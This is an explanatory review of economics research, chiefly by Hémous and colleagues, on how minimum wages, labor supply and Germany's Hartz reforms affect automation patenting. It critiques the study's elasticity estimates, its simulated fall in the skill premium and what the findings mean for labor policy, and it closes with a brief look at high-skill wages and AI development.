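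Recent work on US minimum wages also suggests that higher wages lead to more automation. Amrita Nain and Yan Wang, in a 2025 study summarized by the Cato Institute, found that larger percentage increases in a state's minimum wage led to larger increases in automation patent applications by firms based there. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar manufacturers on either side of state borders and found that a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. That implies an elasticity of about 0.8, but this is for adoption rather than invention, and a minimum wage directly affects only part of a plant's payroll.

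Another test uses labor supply, since more available workers should make automation less attractive. *Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) studied ethnic Germans who moved from Eastern Europe to West Germany. From 1996, most West German states assigned these mainly low-skilled newcomers to regions by quota, so they could no longer choose places with plenty of jobs. Across 127 regions, a 10% larger low-skilled workforce lowered automation's share of patents by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 27%. The number of other patents hardly changed.

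Danzer and colleagues' result points in the same direction as the wage study's, but the mechanism is different. They found no effect on wages, which German unions and regulation kept fairly rigid. Firms hired more people instead. The effect on automation inventions appeared only where workers had been scarce, and it peaked in the fourth year and then faded. It came mainly from large manufacturers' inventions for production processes, which suggests that these firms were automating their own plants. The result supports the idea that scarce labor encourages automation, but it can't confirm an elasticity with respect to wages.

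Historical evidence is mixed. Shmuel San studied US farming after the government ended a program for Mexican guest workers in 1964, and found that invention increased for the crops that had depended on those workers. But Kirk Doran and Chungeun Yoon found that low-skilled immigration to the United States in the early 20th century raised the overall rate of invention. Both findings can be right, because Doran and Yoon counted inventions of all kinds. Immigrants may encourage invention in general, for example by enlarging the market, while making it less profitable to replace workers.

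## Minimum wages, the Hartz reforms and labor policy

The regressions on wages in 41 countries can't trace a wage rise to its cause, so Hémous and colleagues also studied two more specific changes in labor costs, which were changes in minimum wages and the Hartz reforms that made low-skill labor cheaper in Germany. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts. Hémous and colleagues present the Hartz and wage results as consistent, but the Hartz estimate is much too large to match the wage results.

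### The minimum-wage test

Hémous et al. reran their main regressions with each firm's exposure-weighted minimum wage in place of the low-skill wage. The minimum-wage data cover only 22 of the 41 countries, and the sample has 3,154 firms.

Some of these countries had no legal minimum wage for all or part of the period. For Germany, the authors used the lowest rates that unions and employers had agreed on in manufacturing. For Ireland, which introduced a minimum wage in 2000, they estimated earlier values from the raises in national pay agreements. The test therefore doesn't capture government policy alone. Bargained rates can rise because employers need workers, and Germany makes up about a fifth of the average firm's exposure.

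| Customers' minimum wages | Country-year effects | Elasticity | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | No | 1.8 to 2.2 | All three estimates at the 5% level |
| All countries | Yes | 1.8 to 2.0 | All three at the 10% level only |
| Foreign only | Yes | 1.4 to 2.6 | Two at the 10% level, one not significant |

The foreign minimum-wage estimates are at most about half as large as those for low-skill wages. The authors give three reasons to expect smaller numbers: low-skill factory workers usually earn more than the minimum, the minimum wage is only part of what an employer pays, and the data leave out nearly half of the countries. The estimates became more precise when the authors kept only firms with at least two automation patents.

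By the same reasoning, the elasticities of about 2 for all countries look rather high. Suppose a 10% higher minimum wage raises the average pay of low-skill factory workers by 3%. With a wage elasticity of 3, firms would file about 9% more automation patents, so the minimum-wage elasticity would be 0.9. All nine estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with 0.9. They may also be too high because minimum wages tend to rise along with other low wages, which these regressions don't hold constant.

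### Germany's Hartz reforms

The German government drafted the Hartz reforms in 2002 and introduced them in stages between January 2003 and January 2005. It reorganized the employment agencies, deregulated temporary work, subsidized the wages of people who had trouble finding jobs, and cut social contributions on low-paid jobs. It also reduced benefits for the long-term unemployed. Economists such as Michael Krause and Harald Uhlig credit the reforms with increasing the supply of labor and helping employers and job seekers find each other.

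From 2003, low-skill labor costs in Germany stagnated while high-skill costs kept rising. Firms that sold labor-replacing machines in Germany therefore had less reason to invent new ones.

The authors excluded German firms because the reforms could have affected them in other ways, for example by changing the cost of their own staff. A Swiss or Japanese machine maker would have felt the reforms mainly through its German customers. For 2,156 foreign firms, the authors estimated how automation patenting from 1997 to 2014 varied with exposure to Germany. In simplified form,

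$$E(PAT_{i,t})=\exp\left(\beta_t\,\kappa_{i,DE}+\beta_K K_{i,t-2}+\delta_i+\delta_{j,t}+\delta_{c,t}\right),$$

where $\kappa_{i,DE}$ is the firm's exposure weight for Germany, $K$ stands for its stocks of past patents, and the $\delta$ terms are the same fixed effects as in the wage regressions. The coefficient $\beta_t$ measures how much more a firm exposed to Germany patented in year $t$, compared with 2005.

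The coefficient for 2010 is −2.71. The paper's example is a firm with an exposure weight of 0.1, close to the sample average of 0.105. Its automation patents grew 27.1% less between 2005 and 2010 than those of a firm with no German exposure. The 27.1% is an approximation that works well only for small changes, and the exact figure is $1-e^{-0.271}$, or about 24%.

The timing fits the theory at first. More exposed firms slightly increased their automation patenting from 1999 to 2004, and the trend turned downward between 2005 and 2009, two years after the first reforms. But from 2010 the coefficients rose again. Hémous and his coauthors suggest that the reforms had only a temporary effect on invention, or that the Great Recession caused the later rise. Their wage data end in 2009, so they can't test whether low-skill labor in Germany became relatively more expensive again.

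A general loss of interest in the German market could also have reduced automation patents. To check this, Hémous and his coauthors compared automation patents with other machinery patents at 5,416 firms from 2000 to 2010. Before 2005, a firm with a German weight of 0.1 was shifting toward automation by about 4.6% a year, relative to a firm with no exposure. After 2005, it shifted away by about 6.4% a year. This break in the trend is significant at the 1% level and similar in size in all four versions of the test.

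The comparison makes a slump in all machinery an unlikely explanation. But the more exposed firms were already on a different path before the reforms, and studies of this kind are most convincing when the two groups move in parallel until the policy changes. The authors have to assume that the earlier shift toward automation would have continued without the reforms. If those firms were in a burst of automation that was about to end anyway, the data would show a similar break.

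### Checking the size of the Hartz effect

In the June 2024 manuscript, Hémous and colleagues compare the 27.1% with a prediction from the wage regressions. Between 2003 and 2008, Germany's inverse skill premium fell by 12.3% relative to the rest of the world. Multiplying this by an elasticity of 2.5 gives a prediction of 30.8%, which they treat as confirmation.

However, the 30.8% prediction is for a firm that sells only in Germany, while the 27.1% is for a firm with a tenth of its market there. A 12.3% fall in Germany lowers the second firm's measure by only about 1.2%, so the predicted drop in its automation patents is about 3%.

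| | Firm with a German weight of 0.1 | Firm selling only in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the firm's inverse skill premium | 1.2% | 12.3% |
| Predicted fall in automation patents (elasticity 2.5) | 3% | 31% |
| Fall implied by the coefficient of −2.71 | 24% | 93% |

On the paper's scale, the estimated effect is therefore about nine times the predicted effect. Wages alone could produce it only if the elasticity were around 22. Even with an elasticity of 4.4, the highest estimate for the foreign inverse skill premium, the predicted effect for the firm in the first column is only about 5%.

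For a firm that sells only in Germany, the estimated trend break is −1.10 a year, with a 95% interval from about −1.75 to −0.45. The wage elasticity predicts a decline of about 0.06 a year, and sampling error probably can't explain the gap.

The wage data may not capture the full effect of the reforms. The reforms made it easier to fill vacancies and use temporary workers, which lowers the cost of employing people without necessarily changing hourly pay. Inventors may also have expected cheap labor to last, and so responded more strongly than they would to an ordinary wage change. But the gap that both explanations would have to account for is very large, and the recovery after 2010 doesn't fit well with the idea that inventors expected a permanent change.

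Alternatively, much of the decline may have been unrelated to the reforms. Firms that sell a lot in Germany may also sell more in neighboring countries, whose economies changed in the same years. The year 2010 is also near the bottom of the curve and follows the financial crisis, so it is a poor year for isolating the effect of a 2003 reform. The Hartz study is useful evidence about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't independently confirm an elasticity between 2 and 5.

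### A simulated fall in the skill premium

To show what their elasticities could mean for the economy, Hémous and his coauthors simulated a permanent 10% fall in the skill premium in every country, starting in 1995. They used an elasticity of 2.55 for automation patents and 0.52 for other machinery patents. With a hypothetical 12 automation patents and 88 others, this fall would raise the counts to about 15 and 93, and automation's share from 12% to 14%.

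That is only the direct effect. The authors also recalculated the knowledge spillovers year by year, which required predicting both the number and location of inventions. They ran the simulation 800 times. On average over 1997 to 2011, automation's simulated share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, 2.3 points of that beyond the direct effect. The actual share among these firms rose by 4.4 points over the same period.

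Hémous and his coauthors then multiplied the 4.3 points by their results for US industries, where a higher automation share went with less routine work and a lower labor share. This implies a fall of 6.1 centiles per decade in routine cognitive tasks, compared with an actual average fall of about 2.5. They also report a fall of 5.6 percentage points per decade in labor's share of manufacturing income and compare it with an actual fall of 5.2.

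The labor-share comparison appears to mix two time units. The underlying regression uses the total change from 1980 to 1998, so the simulated 5.6-point effect should cover 18 years, or about 3.1 points per decade. The labor share actually fell by 9.3 points over that period, which is the 5.2 points per decade that the authors quote. The simulated effect would then be about 60% of the actual decline instead of slightly more than all of it.

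Even the corrected figure requires a lot of extrapolation. A rise of 4.3 points is more than three times the standard deviation of the automation share across US industries, which is 1.3 points. A comparison between industries also can't show what happens when automation rises in all of them, since workers and customers can't then move to the less automated ones.

The authors warn against treating the simulation as a forecast, mainly because it keeps the skill premium fixed after the initial fall. In reality, the new machines would reduce demand for low-skill workers and push the premium back up. That would weaken the incentive to invent more and dampen the response that spillovers amplify in the simulation.

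A fuller calculation needs a model in which wages and technology affect each other. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), an article on whether markets steer technology in the right direction, Daron Acemoglu used the team's estimates to calibrate a model of directed technical change. If inventors hardly respond to prices, distorting the price of labor has little effect on which machines they create. The effect can be large if the elasticity is between 2 and 5, but the model's results may differ considerably between those two values.

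### What follows for labor policy

Hémous and colleagues conclude that labor-market policies can lead to technological responses, so a policy's long-term effects may differ from its short-term effects. In CORDIS's *Automation and Income Distribution*, a report on the EU grant behind the project, Hémous says a higher minimum wage may reduce employment more than economists previously thought if it encourages new automation technology.

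Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that higher minimum wages led US manufacturers to adopt more robots, but new inventions take longer to arrive. A study that finds no job losses two years after a minimum-wage increase could be right about those years and still miss a later effect. By contrast, hiring subsidies and policies that increase the supply of low-skill labor may protect more jobs in the long run than at first, because they also make labor-saving inventions less profitable.

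The size of the response depends on how much of the machine makers' market a policy covers. The United States makes up about 21% of the average firm's exposure. If American low-skill wages rose by 10%, the average firm's wage measure would rise by roughly 2%, and with an elasticity of 3 it would file about 6% more automation patents. A minimum-wage increase would have a smaller effect if it affected only some workers or took place in a small country. But machine makers can also sell the resulting machines in countries where wages haven't changed.

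Other effects of a higher minimum wage could even reduce automation innovation. In Chu, Cozzi and Fan's growth model, a higher minimum wage increases automation and innovation only if low-skilled and high-skilled workers are poor substitutes in production (an elasticity of substitution below 1). If they are good substitutes, both fall. A likely reason is that firms then need more skilled workers in production, which leaves fewer for research. The patent regressions can't measure this effect because they hold high-skill wages constant.

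The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that welcomes automation, has drawn stronger conclusions from the patent study. ITIF (2021) used the April 2021 draft to recommend policies that raise low-skill wages, including expansionary fiscal and monetary policy for full employment, so that the United States could compete with China in automation technology. In another commentary, ITIF called automation "one of the best responses" to higher labor costs.

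The study doesn't show that higher American wages would give American inventors an advantage. German and Japanese firms that sell in the United States would respond to those wages too. American firms might respond more because they usually sell more at home, but the study didn't estimate the effect on competition between countries. ITIF's second commentary also misreads the larger elasticities as the effect on patents filed abroad, when they measure the effect of wages abroad on all of a firm's automation patents.

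By contrast, the American Ceramic Society's website concludes from the study that people are right to worry that higher wages will reduce employment in jobs that machines could do. That may be true, but the study's main results are about patents, and the authors didn't measure how many jobs a minimum wage creates or destroys.

Evidence on how automation affects employment is mixed. Mann and Püttmann found that automation raised local employment in the United States. Hémous, whose team defines automation more narrowly, reports the opposite in his account for CORDIS. From 1980 to 2010, US industries that were one standard deviation more exposed to automation lost 16% more of their employment per decade, and other sectors in the affected areas did not make up for the lost factory jobs. Other machinery inventions increased employment. Hémous's results are preliminary, since the team had not written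 the paper when the grant ended in April 2025.

Whether a minimum wage is desirable depends on more than how many jobs it eliminates. Workers who keep their jobs earn more, and better machines can lower prices and take over dangerous tasks, but workers who lose their jobs may not find others. A government would need to know the size of all these effects and then decide how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

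### High-skill wages and AI

Wages could affect the development of AI differently from that of the machines in the study because AI can do some high-skill jobs. Hémous and colleagues leave open how much of recent AI development is a response to rising high-skill wages.

Their theory doesn't give a clear prediction when the workers a machine replaces and those who operate it belong to the same profession. Higher pay for lawyers makes a program that drafts contracts more valuable, but it also raises the cost of having a lawyer check the drafts.

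Testing this would also require different data. Hémous and his coauthors suggest adapting their classification to technologies beyond machinery, but they would need wages by occupation too, because an average wage for all college graduates combines the pay of people a program replaces with the pay of people who build and supervise it. They used education groups because they found no good international data on labor costs by occupation.
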